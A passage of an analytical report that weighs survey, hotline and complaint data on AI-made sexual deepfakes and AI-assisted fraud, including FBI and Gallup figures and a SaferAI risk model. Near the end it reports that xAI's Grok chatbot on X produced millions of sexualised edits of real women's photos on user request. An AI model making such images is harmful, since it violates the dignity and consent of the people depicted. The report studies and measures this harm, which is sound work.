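The same delay makes it harder to see whether AI has replaced older methods. Even if AI had replaced them all at the start of 2025, an 18-year-old surveyed in 2026 would still have reported a real photograph that a former boyfriend shared in 2023. Many respondents in the 2026 survey spent their early teens without easy access to AI tools, so AI's share of recent cases is probably above 26%.

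A lifetime question also counts each person only once. Suppose a girl's former boyfriend shared a real photograph of her in 2023 and a classmate shared a fake one in 2025. The second offence may be entirely due to AI, but the total does not rise because she was already a victim. This may be common, since the median victim in the 2026 survey reported two incidents.

A survey question about sharing misses cases where a boy makes a fake nude of a classmate and keeps it on his phone, and threats that the offender never carries out. Some respondents may also answer no after somebody has shared a fake, because they don't think of it as an image "of" them. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, asked adults separately whether anyone had made, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes of them. They found 2.2% had experienced at least one of the three,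 but only 1.3% said somebody had shared the material, so a question about sharing alone would have missed about two fifths of the victims.

This matters more for AI than for older methods. Making a fake with AI takes so little effort that many users may do it out of curiosity and do nothing further with the image, while somebody who spends an evening with a photo editor more likely plans to use the result. If so, the Australian question captures a smaller share of AI-involved cases than of older ones, and a comparison over time will understate what AI has added. How much harm an unseen picture does is a separate question, but the person in it didn't agree to it and could still find out about it later.

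### Why more boys than girls report AI

In both Australian surveys, girls were more likely than boys to say that someone had shared sexual images of them. But among victims in 2026, 37.5% of boys and 19.7% of girls reported AI involvement. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that AI-facilitated abuse "disproportionately targeted boys".

The data don't establish that boys are more likely than girls to experience AI-involved image sharing. Among victims, girls have a lower share of cases involving AI partly because they suffer so much more abuse of the older kind. Among all boys and girls in the sample, AI-involved sharing happened to 1.9% of boys and 1.5% of girls. That is about 18 boys and 13 girls, so the difference could easily be chance. The evidence of a difference is firmer for AI-involved solicitation by adults, which happened to about 1.5% of boys and 0.5% of girls. This would fit schemes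 in which a man uses AI to pose as a teenage girl.

Other surveys have found similar results. In the ten-country study by Umbach and colleagues, 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said somebody had made a sexual deepfake of them. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says AI-made intimate images overwhelmingly target women and girls, and counts of images on websites and forums support this.

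Part of the contradiction comes from what each method measures. A website count includes only posted material, and one actress may account for hundreds of items. A survey counts people, but only those who know what happened to them. Umbach and colleagues suggest that some images of men come from extortion, where the offender may never publish anything. An extortion victim always knows about the image because the offender has to tell him, but a woman whose face circulates on a closed forum may never find out.

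Joke answers may also distort the results, because when an experience is rare, a few respondents who tick boxes for fun can make up a large share of the apparent victims. If young men do this more often than women, they will seem to suffer and commit more abuse than they really do. Men did report more of both in the ten-country survey, but this could also be because young men used the technology more, on one another as well as on women.

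Even if as many men as women were victims, the harm could still be unequal. The same ten-country survey also covered abuse with real images. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) found that men and women experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse at the same overall rate, but women reported greater harm. *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (2026) attributes the difference to sexual double standards, which make a fabricated image far more damaging to a woman's reputation than to a man's.

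### What offenders admit

Surveys of offenders give more direct evidence of what would have happened without AI. Rebecca Umbach, a researcher at Google, and colleagues asked 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States about their behaviour since turning 18. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 3.2% admitted making, sharing or threatening to share AI-made sexual images of someone without consent. A further 1.4% reported doing the same with images altered by other means, and 0.5% weren't sure whether AI was involved.

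The total in Hedrih's account is probably weighted by adult population, which would explain why it looks inconsistent with the national figures. Those are 6.1% for Britain, 3.5% for Australia and 2.6% for the United States, with a simple average of 4.1%. The United States has more than three quarters of the adults in the three countries, so weighting lowers the average to about 3.2%. Umbach's earlier survey used the same weighting.

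The comparison between 3.2% and 1.4% is some of the better evidence against displacement. The questions covered respondents' whole adult lives, and photo-editing software was available for most of that time. Someone who pasted a colleague's face onto a nude body in 2008 should be among the 1.4% who admitted using photo editing. A few years of AI tools have produced more than twice as many admitted offenders as decades of photo editing did. If AI had only replaced editing by hand, the people now using it would, without it, have taken up editing at a far higher rate than earlier generations did.

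Three things weaken the inference. People forget or play down what they did long ago. Some may also assume that any app that alters a photograph uses AI, which would shift cases from the smaller figure to the larger. And AI may be replacing abuse that involves no alteration. For example, a man who wants revenge on a former girlfriend may now make a fake image of her instead of sharing a real photograph.

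Offenders' choice of targets somewhat supports this last possibility. According to Hedrih, people who admitted AI-made abuse most often targeted current or former sexual partners. In the ten-country survey, most victims of image-based abuse of every kind also named a current or former partner as the offender. Many AI offenders therefore have the same relationship to their victims as offenders did before, and some probably had real images they could have used instead.

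Their motives suggest added harm. The most common reasons for making the images were to experiment with the technology and to show off, and people who shared them most often said it was for fun or as a joke. People who were trying out a new tool couldn't have done so without it, so d should be low for this group. It should be higher for the 22% of makers who wanted to destroy the target's reputation and the 12% who wanted money, since rumours, real photographs and bare threats would also have served them. Some respondents (0.3%) had threatened to share altered images that did not exist, which shows that extortion doesn't always require an image, whether made with AI or not.

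Flynn et al. (2025), in *Sexualized deepfake abuse*, interviewed 10 offenders and 15 victims in Australia. They found similarities between deepfake abuse and other sexual abuse that relies on technology, but also stressed that the tools were accessible and the images easy to make. Ten offenders are too few to estimate what share would have committed abuse without them.

The two offender surveys can't reliably show whether sexual deepfake abuse became more common. In mid-2023, 2.6% of Americans and 2.4% of Australians admitted making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. In the later survey, the figures were 2.6% and 3.5%. The earlier survey counted only videos and used a different panel company. Adding still images should have raised the later figures even if nobody's behaviour had changed, so the flat American figure is a little surprising. The later survey had about 2,400 respondents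 per country and the earlier one had fewer, which is too few to distinguish growth from random variation in either country.

### From 2.2% of adults to 36.3% of teenagers

Estimates of how many people have been victims of AI-made sexual images vary widely. The highest in recent research comes from a January 2025 survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17, reported in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026). In that sample, 36.3% said somebody had made a naked AI image of them without their permission, and 33.2% said somebody had shared one.

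| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults in ten countries, May–June 2023 | Deepfake video made, shared or threatened since age 18 | 2.2% |
| Cubitt and colleagues | 1,894 Australians aged 16–18, March–April 2026 | Sexual image shared before age 18, AI involved | 1.7% |
| Steel | 557 Americans aged 13–17, January 2025 | Naked AI image made without permission, ever | 36.3% |

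The adult figure is low partly because Umbach and colleagues defined the abuse narrowly. Respondents who reported digitally altered images were counted only if they said that the material was a video and then that the video was a deepfake. A woman whose colleague had run her photograph through a *nudification tool* would not have been counted, because the result was a still image. Only 28.1% of respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography, so some victims may not have recognised the word. The survey also took place in mid-2023, early in the spread of easy-to-use tools, and respondents' average age was 46.

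People often misquote this result too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2.2% as the share of people who said somebody had generated intimate images of them, but that figure also includes sharing and threats. The share who reported that somebody had made a deepfake of them was 1.2%.

Steel's figure for sharing is about 20 times the figure in the Australian survey of teenagers. Age and date can't explain the gap between the two teenage samples, since the Austral
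respondents were older and were surveyed more than a year later. The gap is even larger for use. In Steel's sample, 55.3% had used a nudification tool to create at least one image, usually of themselves, while 1.7% of the Australians had used AI to generate pornographic content. Some teenagers might not call a nudified selfie pornographic, and the countries may differ, but neither possibility seems enough to explain a thirtyfold gap.

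Recruitment may explain more of it. Steel's ethics rules required parents to see all the questions before consenting, and only 967 of 9,098 agreed. Those who did may be unusually relaxed about the subject, or may already know that something has happened to their child. In the extreme case where none of the children whose parents refused had been victims, the rate across all the invited families would be about 4%. The survey can't rule out a rate that low because so few of the invited parents agreed, but 4% shouldn't be taken as the true rate.

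Some of the answers also appear unreliable. Of the 936 young people who agreed to take part, 264 gave an age outside the range of 13 to 17, although the panel had recruited their parents because they had children of that age. Each question offered five answers, from "I have never done this" to doing it on a regular basis, and four of the five counted as having had the experience. A respondent who clicked at random would therefore count as a victim 80% of the time. If the true rate were 5% and one respondent in ten answered at random, the survey would report 12.5%. Steel used attention checks to remove such people, and about four in ten answers would have to be random to produce 36.3% from a true rate of 5%. Careless answers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but they could explain a significant part of it.

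Steel calls the victimisation figures a lower bound because they leave out images made by adults and images the victims never heard about. The questions do miss these cases, but the sample could still have made the figures too high. The survey is good evidence that American teenagers were using such tools by early 2025, but a poor estimate of how many had become victims.

Prevalence estimates varied this widely before generative AI. Umbach, Henry and Beard cite earlier studies in which between 1.1% and 28.5% of people said that somebody had shared intimate images of them without consent. Those studies used different samples and different wording, such as "posting" or "sending", and "nude" or "intimate" images. An analyst who compared a low figure from 2019 with a high one from 2025 could easily mistake a change in the questionnaire for an effect of AI.

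Some surveys measure exposure instead, which produces even higher numbers because many people can see the same victim's image. In a class of 30, for example, one pupil's picture can be shown to the 29 others. Walsh and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, in which nearly one in five children aged 9 to 17 had been shown someone else's intimate images without that person's consent.

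In the ten-country survey, 22.6% of adults reported having experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse by mid-2023, about ten times the 2.2% who reported a deepfake video. Even if every deepfake victim had been a new victim, AI would have accounted for about a tenth of the people affected by then. That estimate excludes fake still images and is weak evidence for AI's share in 2026.

### What hotlines count

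Hotlines record material that somebody found and reported, so their figures are closer to counts of detections than of victims. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British non-profit that works to remove images of child sexual abuse from the internet. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) reports that the IWF identified more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024.

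The recorded increase depends on how well analysts recognise AI material. According to Euronews, they label an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes or if the victim identifies it as such. The mistakes disappear as the tools improve. Suppose analysts recognised 80% of AI images one year and 60% the next. A 14% rise in recognised images would then mean a 52% rise in the true number. Analysts would count the images they missed as ordinary photographs, which would hide any fall in that kind of abuse, so hotline data could understate displacement.

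The number of children is even harder to determine. An offender can generate hundreds of pictures of one child, and some pictures show no identifiable child. According to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), others depict children who had not previously been abused, or survivors of earlier abuse whose real images were already in circulation. Children in the first group are new victims. The survivors are existing victims whom AI harms further, and counting people would miss that harm while counting images would exaggerate it.

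Hotlines also cover only some of the places where images circulate. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* mentions both the open web and the dark web, but a fake nude in a private group chat will reach a hotline only if somebody in the group reports it. In the ten-country survey, 30.9% of adult victims of image-based abuse had neither reported it nor told anyone. If a school campaign persuaded more teenagers to report, the count would rise without any increase in abuse.

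The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American counterpart, gets most of its reports from technology companies, which must by law report abuse material they find on their services. Its count therefore depends heavily on how hard a few large companies look and on what they label AI-related. That label can cover a new synthetic image, a user's request that a chatbot refused, or an old photograph in a collection of training data.

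Press reports have attributed much of the centre's 2025 rise in AI-related reports to one company's scans of its training data. If they are right, that part of the rise is not evidence of new AI-made abuse. Developers train image models on enormous collections of pictures from the internet, and some of these collections contain photographs of real abuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a 2023 study that found hundreds of such images in an open dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. A company that finds old photographs like these in its data should report them, even though nobody used AI to make them.

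One company's scan of its training data can dominate the count. Suppose companies report 1,000 newly made AI images one year and 1,200 the next, when one company also reports 50,000 matches from its training data. The total would rise 51-fold even though the number of new images rose by 20%. For such figures to be useful in estimating marginal harm, the centre would need to publish them by company and separate newly generated images from known photographs and from text requests.

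### A survey that could detect displacement

Repeating the Australian survey every year would be a good start, if the researchers kept the same age range, recruitment and wording. They should also ask about offending in the past 12 months, so that a change appears within a year.

The survey questions would need to separate real photographs, images altered without AI and images made with AI, and ask whether and how often somebody had made, threatened to share or shared each kind. Real photographs should be counted separately because an offender who already has one has less use for a fake. Replacement should appear first among images altered without AI, because a nudification tool is the closest substitute for a photo editor. If those cases fell by about as much as AI cases rose, AI tools would probably have replaced the older method. If they stayed level as AI cases rose, the AI cases would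 probably be additional.

The survey should also include a kind of abuse that AI image tools are unlikely to replace, such as secret filming in changing rooms. If that category fell along with the others, it would suggest a general decline or a change in who was answering. The solicitation question served this purpose only roughly in the Australian comparison, because an adult who can generate sexual images of a child may have less reason to ask for real ones. To detect joke answers, researchers could ask about a made-up app and count how many people say they have used it.

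Researchers should ask offenders about their past. If a man had never altered or shared an intimate image before he made a sexual fake with AI, his offence is more likely to be one that would not have happened without AI than if he had done so for years. Researchers could also ask what he would have done without the tool. His answer would be less reliable than his history, and teenagers have little history to report, so it would be better to follow the same people from about the age of 13 than to question them once.

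This requires much larger samples. A survey needs about 7,100 people in each round, nearly four times as many as in the 2026 study, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in lifetime prevalence from 7.6% to 6.4%. Questions about the past year show changes sooner but record fewer cases, so detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% in the share of teenagers affected each year would take almost 14,000 people per round. Splitting the results by gender and type of image would take more.

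## Fraud: how much of the loss is due to AI?

Fraud is in some ways easier to measure than image abuse. Most of the harm is financial, and victims have a reason to report it because a bank may be able to recover their money. But the size of a loss doesn't show whether the fraudster used AI, or whether he would have got the money without it.

### What the FBI's AI category measures

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to include figures on AI. The center labelled 22,364 of the year's 1,008,597 complaints (2.2%) "AI related". Those complaints reported losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion reported in total.

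The centre applies the label when a complaint mentions artificial intelligence, whether or not anyone has established that the offender used it. The category includes a man who reports that a cloned voice of his daughter begged him for bail money. Read literally, the rule also covers a man who put his savings into a scheme whose sellers advertised an "AI trading bot" that never existed, even though they may have written the whole pitch without AI. The category leaves out a woman who lost money to a fluent email written by a language model but never suspected that one was involved.

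| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses from this crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
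| Copyright and counterfeit goods | 63 | $10.1 million | 37.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

The last column was calculated from the FBI's totals. In business email compromise (second row), a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payment. The odd figure for copyright and counterfeit goods suggests that the AI-related label covers more than AI-assisted fraud. Some of those 63 people may have been complaining about how an AI company used their work, though the FBI doesn't describe the cases. The FBI's full breakdown covers only 13,496 of the AI-related complaints and $799 million of the losses, so about two fifths of the complaints have no published crime type.

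The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't mean that AI doubles the cost of a scam, because investment fraud, which is expensive with or without AI, makes up 71% of the AI-related losses but only 41% of all losses. Within investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 in AI-related complaints and $118,500 overall. Even this smaller gap could arise because people who have lost more write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

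News reports have treated the label as firmer than it is. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million in investment losses as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, but the FBI reports only that complainants referred to AI. SecureWorld, in *FBI* (2026), calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". AI-involved losses probably are higher than that, and the FBI notes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the figure is not a floor for AI-attributable losses, because some of the money would have gone to fraudsters anyway.

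### Why Gallup's share is higher

Complaint data leave out victims who don't report their losses. To reach these people, Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026, with funding from banks, telecommunications companies and technology companies, including Meta. According to Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), 5.8% of adults said they had personally been deceived by a scammer into losing money in 2025, with an average loss of $4,371. Applied to 267 million adults, these figures imply a total loss of about $68 billion.

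The 95% interval runs from $33 billion to $114 billion because a few very large losses strongly affect the average. Among all the scams respondents described, including those against other household members, the median loss was $500 and the mean was $5,578. Gallup asked only about each household's most costly scam, which would make the total too low. Respondents who mistakenly reported a 2024 scam as happening in 2025 would make it too high.

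The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, received reports of $16 billion in fraud losses in its 2025 fiscal year, less than a quarter of Gallup's estimate. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, cites an FTC figure of $7.9 billion for investment scams, the largest category in both the FTC's and the FBI's data. Adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice, because some people report to both. In Gallup's survey, victims reported 10% of scams to the FTC, 7% to federal law enforcement and 13% to at least one of the two, so they reported about 4% to both.

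Respondents said that 12% of the scams included AI or a deepfake. With 472 people describing a scam, sampling error alone gives a range of about 9% to 15%. Gallup's 12% is a share of scams, while the FBI's 4.3% is a share of dollars. The gap is wider when cases are compared with cases, since only 2.2% of the FBI's complaints mention AI. Part of the difference arises because the FBI also takes complaints about things other than scams, such as harassment and data breaches. But even if all 22,364 AI-related complaints concerned fraud, they would make up only 4.9% of the FBI's 452,868 fraud complaints.

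Selective reporting doesn't explain the rest. Victims told Gallup they had reported 3% of scams under $125 to federal authorities, 11% of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those costing $2,000 or more. Even if every AI scam had cost less than $125, these rates would reduce AI's share only from 12% of scams to about 2.8% of federal reports. The FBI's AI-related complaints average $40,000, and if AI scams are costlier than others, they should make up a larger share of complaints than of scams.

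The more likely explanation is that Gallup asked every victim whether the scam had included AI, whereas the FBI counted only complainants who mentioned it. Someone trying to get a bank transfer reversed has little reason to add that the caller's voice sounded artificial.

Asking victims directly whether fraudsters used AI also produces errors, because they have to guess. If fraudsters used AI in 40% of scams, and victims noticed it in a quarter of those cases and wrongly suspected it in 3% of the others, 11.8% of victims would report AI use. If fraudsters used AI in only 5% of scams, and victims noticed it in 80% of those cases and wrongly suspected it in 8% of the others, the figure would be 11.6%. Gallup's 12% is compatible with both scenarios, and Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect. The first scenario may be closer to the truth, at least for organised fraud, since all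 34 scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT daily for tasks that a victim would never see.

### From AI-related to AI-attributable losses

The attribution formula, A(1 − d·r), estimates how much loss AI added. A is the AI-involved losses, d is the share of those losses from frauds that would have happened anyway, and r is the relative harm of older methods. Nobody has measured d or r for the FBI's complaints, so the table uses three sets of assumptions.

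In the first scenario, established gangs use AI mainly to save labour. In the second, most of the frauds would still have happened, but with generic messages that work about half as well. The r of 0.56 comes from the phishing experiment in Braunschweig, assuming that losses are proportional to clicks. In the third, most of the fraudsters could not or would not have acted without AI. The last column applies the same assumptions to $8.2 billion, which is 12% of Gallup's $68 billion, assuming that AI scams cost as much on average as other scams.

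| Assumption | d | r | AI-attributable, from the FBI's $893 million | AI-attributable, from Gallup's $8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly displacement | 0.9 | 0.95 | $130 million | $1.2 billion |
| Weaker older methods | 0.7 | 0.56 | $543 million | $5.0 billion |
| Mostly new fraud | 0.25 | 0.5 | $782 million | $7.1 billion |

The highest estimate is about 55 times the lowest. The choice of A accounts for a factor of nine, and the choice of d and r for a factor of six. The range leaves out the possibility that AI replaced people who were more persuasive than it. If d were 0.9 and r were 1.2, for example, the FBI figure would imply that AI had reduced losses by about $71 million.

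The largest estimate combines assumptions that don't fit together well. A broad count of AI-involved fraud includes gangs that used a chatbot only to translate a message or correct its grammar. Most of those frauds would have happened anyway and taken nearly as much money. If A includes these routine uses, d and r should be closer to 1. An analyst who takes A from the broadest count and d from the most dramatic cases will overestimate how much AI has added to the loss.

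Investment fraud affects the estimate most because it accounts for so much of the loss. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes them largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run them. These enterprises already had a workforce before they began using chatbots, which suggests a high d. If r is 0.9, lowering d from 0.9 to 0.5 for investment fraud alone raises its AI-attributable loss from $120 million to $348 million.

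By comparison, victims reported just over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice. AI's contribution is easiest to picture in this type of fraud, but attributing all of these losses to AI would hardly change the total. The amount is small partly because few victims report, and it doesn't include the fear that such calls cause.

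### Why rising losses don't measure AI's effect

Reported losses have roughly doubled since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. They were already rising quickly before that.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Rise over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
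| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

To estimate how much of this growth is due to AI, an analyst has to assume what losses would have been without it. If they would have stayed at their 2022 level, AI added $10.6 billion in 2025. Without AI, losses might instead have kept growing by about $3 billion a year, as they did on average from 2020 to 2022. They would then have reached $19.5 billion, and AI added only $1.4 billion. If they would have kept growing by the same percentage each year, they would have reached almost $40 billion, which implies that AI prevented nearly $19 billion of fraud. This last conclusion is hard to believe, since the early growth coincided with a pandemic and a cryptocurrency boom. But the yearly totals alone are not enough to choose between the other two.

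The FBI's AI figures can't establish how much of the loss is due to AI, because the centre did not track AI in 2023 or 2024. Losses rose by $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if all the AI-related losses were new that year and due to AI, they would account for only about a fifth of that increase. The rest would have to come from AI use that nobody reported or from other causes.

Increased reporting is one possible explanation for the 26% rise in losses in 2025, which combines a 17% rise in the number of complaints with a 7% rise in the average loss. More complaints may mean more fraud, or more victims who know where to complain. Some changes in the data are too abrupt to interpret without knowing how the centre classified complaints. Complaints of phishing and spoofing from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. Cheap AI-written messages could have contributed,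 but so could a wave of hand-written text messages or a change in classification.

Cryptocurrency is another possible cause. Complaints that mention it account for $11.4 billion of the losses in 2025, more than twelve times the $893 million in AI-related losses. Cryptocurrency lets fraudsters move money across borders quickly, which used to be one of the harder parts of fraud. *AI and cryptocurrency scams are costing Americans billions FBI reports*, from the security company Fortra, emphasises the role of both in increasing losses. The two labels overlap heavily. $659 million of the AI-related losses also involved cryptocurrency, so an analyst who attributed to each all the losses under its label would count most of the AI-related losses twice.

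Security companies also publish their own figures, often as large percentage increases in "deepfake fraud". These are weak evidence of added harm even when the companies have counted honestly. For example, a company that checks customers' identities for banks might find 10 deepfakes in 100,000 checks one year and 40 in 200,000 the next. It can truthfully announce a 300% increase, but the rate has only doubled, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. If its software caught 40% of deepfakes in the first year and 80% in the second, the true rate has not changed.

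Such a company also counts attempts that it blocked, which cost the banks' customers nothing. Its figures don't include what the same criminals did before, when they might have used stolen passports or masks. If attempts with forged documents fell as deepfakes rose, the increase in deepfakes would be displacement. A company that sells deepfake detection also has an interest in publishing the most alarming of its accurate figures.

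### Building an estimate from its parts

Researchers can also model how a fraud works and estimate what AI changes at each stage. The most detailed attempt so far is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from a team led by SaferAI. Its nine models range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each multiplies the four factors already described: number of offenders, attempts per offender, success rate and damage. The team first set these factors for a world in which AI gives offenders negligible help, then estimated how AI would change them.

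The phishing model concerns an amateur who works alone for several days with at most $1,000. He picks a small or medium-sized business or a regional bank, researches its staff from public sources, and sends phishing emails to get into an inbox. He then finds a genuine invoice there and changes it so that the payment goes to his own account. The team based this on real cases, including a man who redirected $470,000 in payments by posing as a construction company employee, and a California couple who diverted $2.8 million by changing the details on a health insurance invoice.

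The team drew on figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the press to model the world without AI, and had a specialist review each model. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one specialist, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is reassuring, although it tested only one person, who might have missed smaller errors.

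The team then considered the best AI available in October 2025 and a hypothetical system that could reliably solve every task in two tests of hacking ability. Cybench consists of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench uses real flaws in published software. For each factor, estimators judged what the value would be if a given task were the hardest the AI could do. They gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. A computer then drew thousands of random values for each factor from these ranges and multiplied them across factors to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

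Of the nine models, the phishing model showed the largest proportional increase in expected losses due to the AI of 2025. The estimators attributed this mainly to AI's help with writing personalised emails and collecting information about targets. The number of attacks rose most in the models of phishing and of data theft using purchased passwords.

The number of attempts per offender was not the largest contributor to the change in any of the nine models. The estimators reasoned that making more attempts increases the risk of arrest and requires infrastructure that AI doesn't supply. More of the increase in attacks can therefore come from new offenders than from existing offenders making more attempts.

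The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, because they come from multiplying four uncertain factors. Experts who differ modestly on each factor can differ widely on the total. If AI raises each factor by 10%, expected losses rise by 46%. If it raises each by 30%, losses nearly triple, and at 60% they grow more than sixfold.

### How far the results depend on judgement

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. That model alone required 50 estimates from each of them, every one with a range and a reason. For the other eight models, including the one for phishing, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates while playing five invented experts, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence.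 One human specialist then checked the results for implausible values. The finding that AI raises phishing losses most is therefore based on a single language model's estimates, with a light human check.

Human experts and the language model both made estimates for the ransomware model, which gives some idea of how good the language model's judgement is. Its estimates of the probabilities of success were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of offenders were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the rise in total losses could be more than ten times as large as the language model's. If the same bias affects the phishing model, it understates the rise, especially in the number of attacks. But the humans may also have been wrong, since nobody knows the true values.

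Neither hacking test measures persuasion, the skill that phishing needs, so an estimator has to use an AI's ability to solve a cryptography puzzle to guess how well it writes a persuasive email. The SaferAI-led team acknowledges that it lacked a benchmark for social engineering.

The mismatch also casts doubt on the phishing baseline. Many of the team's figures come from the preceding two or three years, which the team treats as largely free of AI's influence because GPT-4o could solve only 12.5% of the Cybench puzzles in May 2024. That is a good argument for hacking but a poor one for phishing, because GPT-4's phishing emails had already drawn clicks by then in the earlier experiment by Heiding and another team. If the baseline already includes some AI-assisted fraud, the model will underestimate what AI has added.

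Other assumptions push the estimate up. The models assume that every offender makes full use of AI, and they leave out any response from defenders, such as better email filters or a rule that staff must telephone a supplier before changing its bank details. This omission matters especially for invoice fraud, because a phone call can stop the payment however convincing the email is.

Some results also come from how the estimators expressed their uncertainty. In two of the models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected losses fell with the AI of 2025. The estimators thought AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but the team also attributes the fall to ranges that were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. For quantities such as damage, the models calculate the average as the lowest value plus four times the best guess plus the highest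 value, all divided by six. With a lowest value of zero, a best guess of $100,000 and a highest value of $1 million, the average is about $233,000. If an estimator who believes AI makes a typical attack more damaging raises the best guess to $110,000 but gives a range of $50,000 to $200,000, the average falls by about half, to $115,000.

Analysts could replace some of these judgements with measurements. In the like-for-like comparison in Braunschweig, AI personalisation multiplied the click rate by 1.8. If the later steps of an invoice fraud succeeded as often as before and each success cost the same, losses would rise by 80% for the same number of emails. If AI also doubled the number of emails, losses would be 3.6 times as high, and with five times as many emails, nine times as high. Experiments can't measure how much AI increases the number of emails, because researchers decide how many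 to send. Complaints can't be used to measure it either, since they record only the frauds that somebody noticed and reported.

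## Launches, restrictions and bans as natural experiments

When a company launches an image editor, puts it behind a paywall or shuts it down, researchers can count what people did before and afterwards. Such an event is a *natural experiment*, because the researchers didn't arrange the change in access. It might show how many more offences people commit once they have a tool, which experiments and complaints don't show.

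### Estimating what would have happened

Suppose a social network introduced a free image editor in one country on 1 April. A hotline there received 80 reports of fake nudes in January, 90 in February, 100 in March and 160 in April. In a neighbouring country without the editor, reports rose from 50 in March to 65 in April.

| Method | Assumption about April without the editor | Expected reports | Estimated effect |
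|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | Same as March | 100 | 60 |
| Interrupted time series | The earlier rise of 10 a month continues | 110 | 50 |
| Difference-in-differences | The same rise as next door, 15 | 115 | 45 |

A before-and-after comparison is valid only if nothing else would have changed the number of reports. An interrupted time series allows for an existing trend, but the analyst must still assume that the trend would have continued and that nothing else affected reports at the same time, such as a school campaign that encouraged reporting. The analyst also needs far more than three months of earlier data to tell a trend from chance.

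Difference-in-differences removes the effect of the campaign if it ran in both countries. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that reports would have risen equally in both countries without the editor. The analyst still has to decide whether "equally" means by the same number or by the same percentage. If reports would have grown by the neighbour's 30% rather than by its 15 reports, the expected number is 130 and the effect is only 30.

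The tool must also leave the comparison group unaffected. This condition often fails when a website closes, because its users may move to the sites an analyst would use for comparison. If posts on the closed site fall by 100 and posts on another rise by 60 because users moved there, difference-in-differences gives a fall of 160, although the total fell by only 40.

### Image editing on X, December 2025 to January 2026

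Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, joined the social network X in March 2025 with an account that replies publicly when a user mentions it. People soon asked it to alter pictures. *Asking Grok* (2026), which sampled 452,045 of its replies from that spring, cites requests such as turning a car black. That summer, according to Euronews (2026), xAI added an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content.

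On 29 December 2025, X made it easier to edit images with Grok. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the feature was free, with daily limits. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and users flooded Grok's account with requests to undress women in photographs. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

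In a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of these, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

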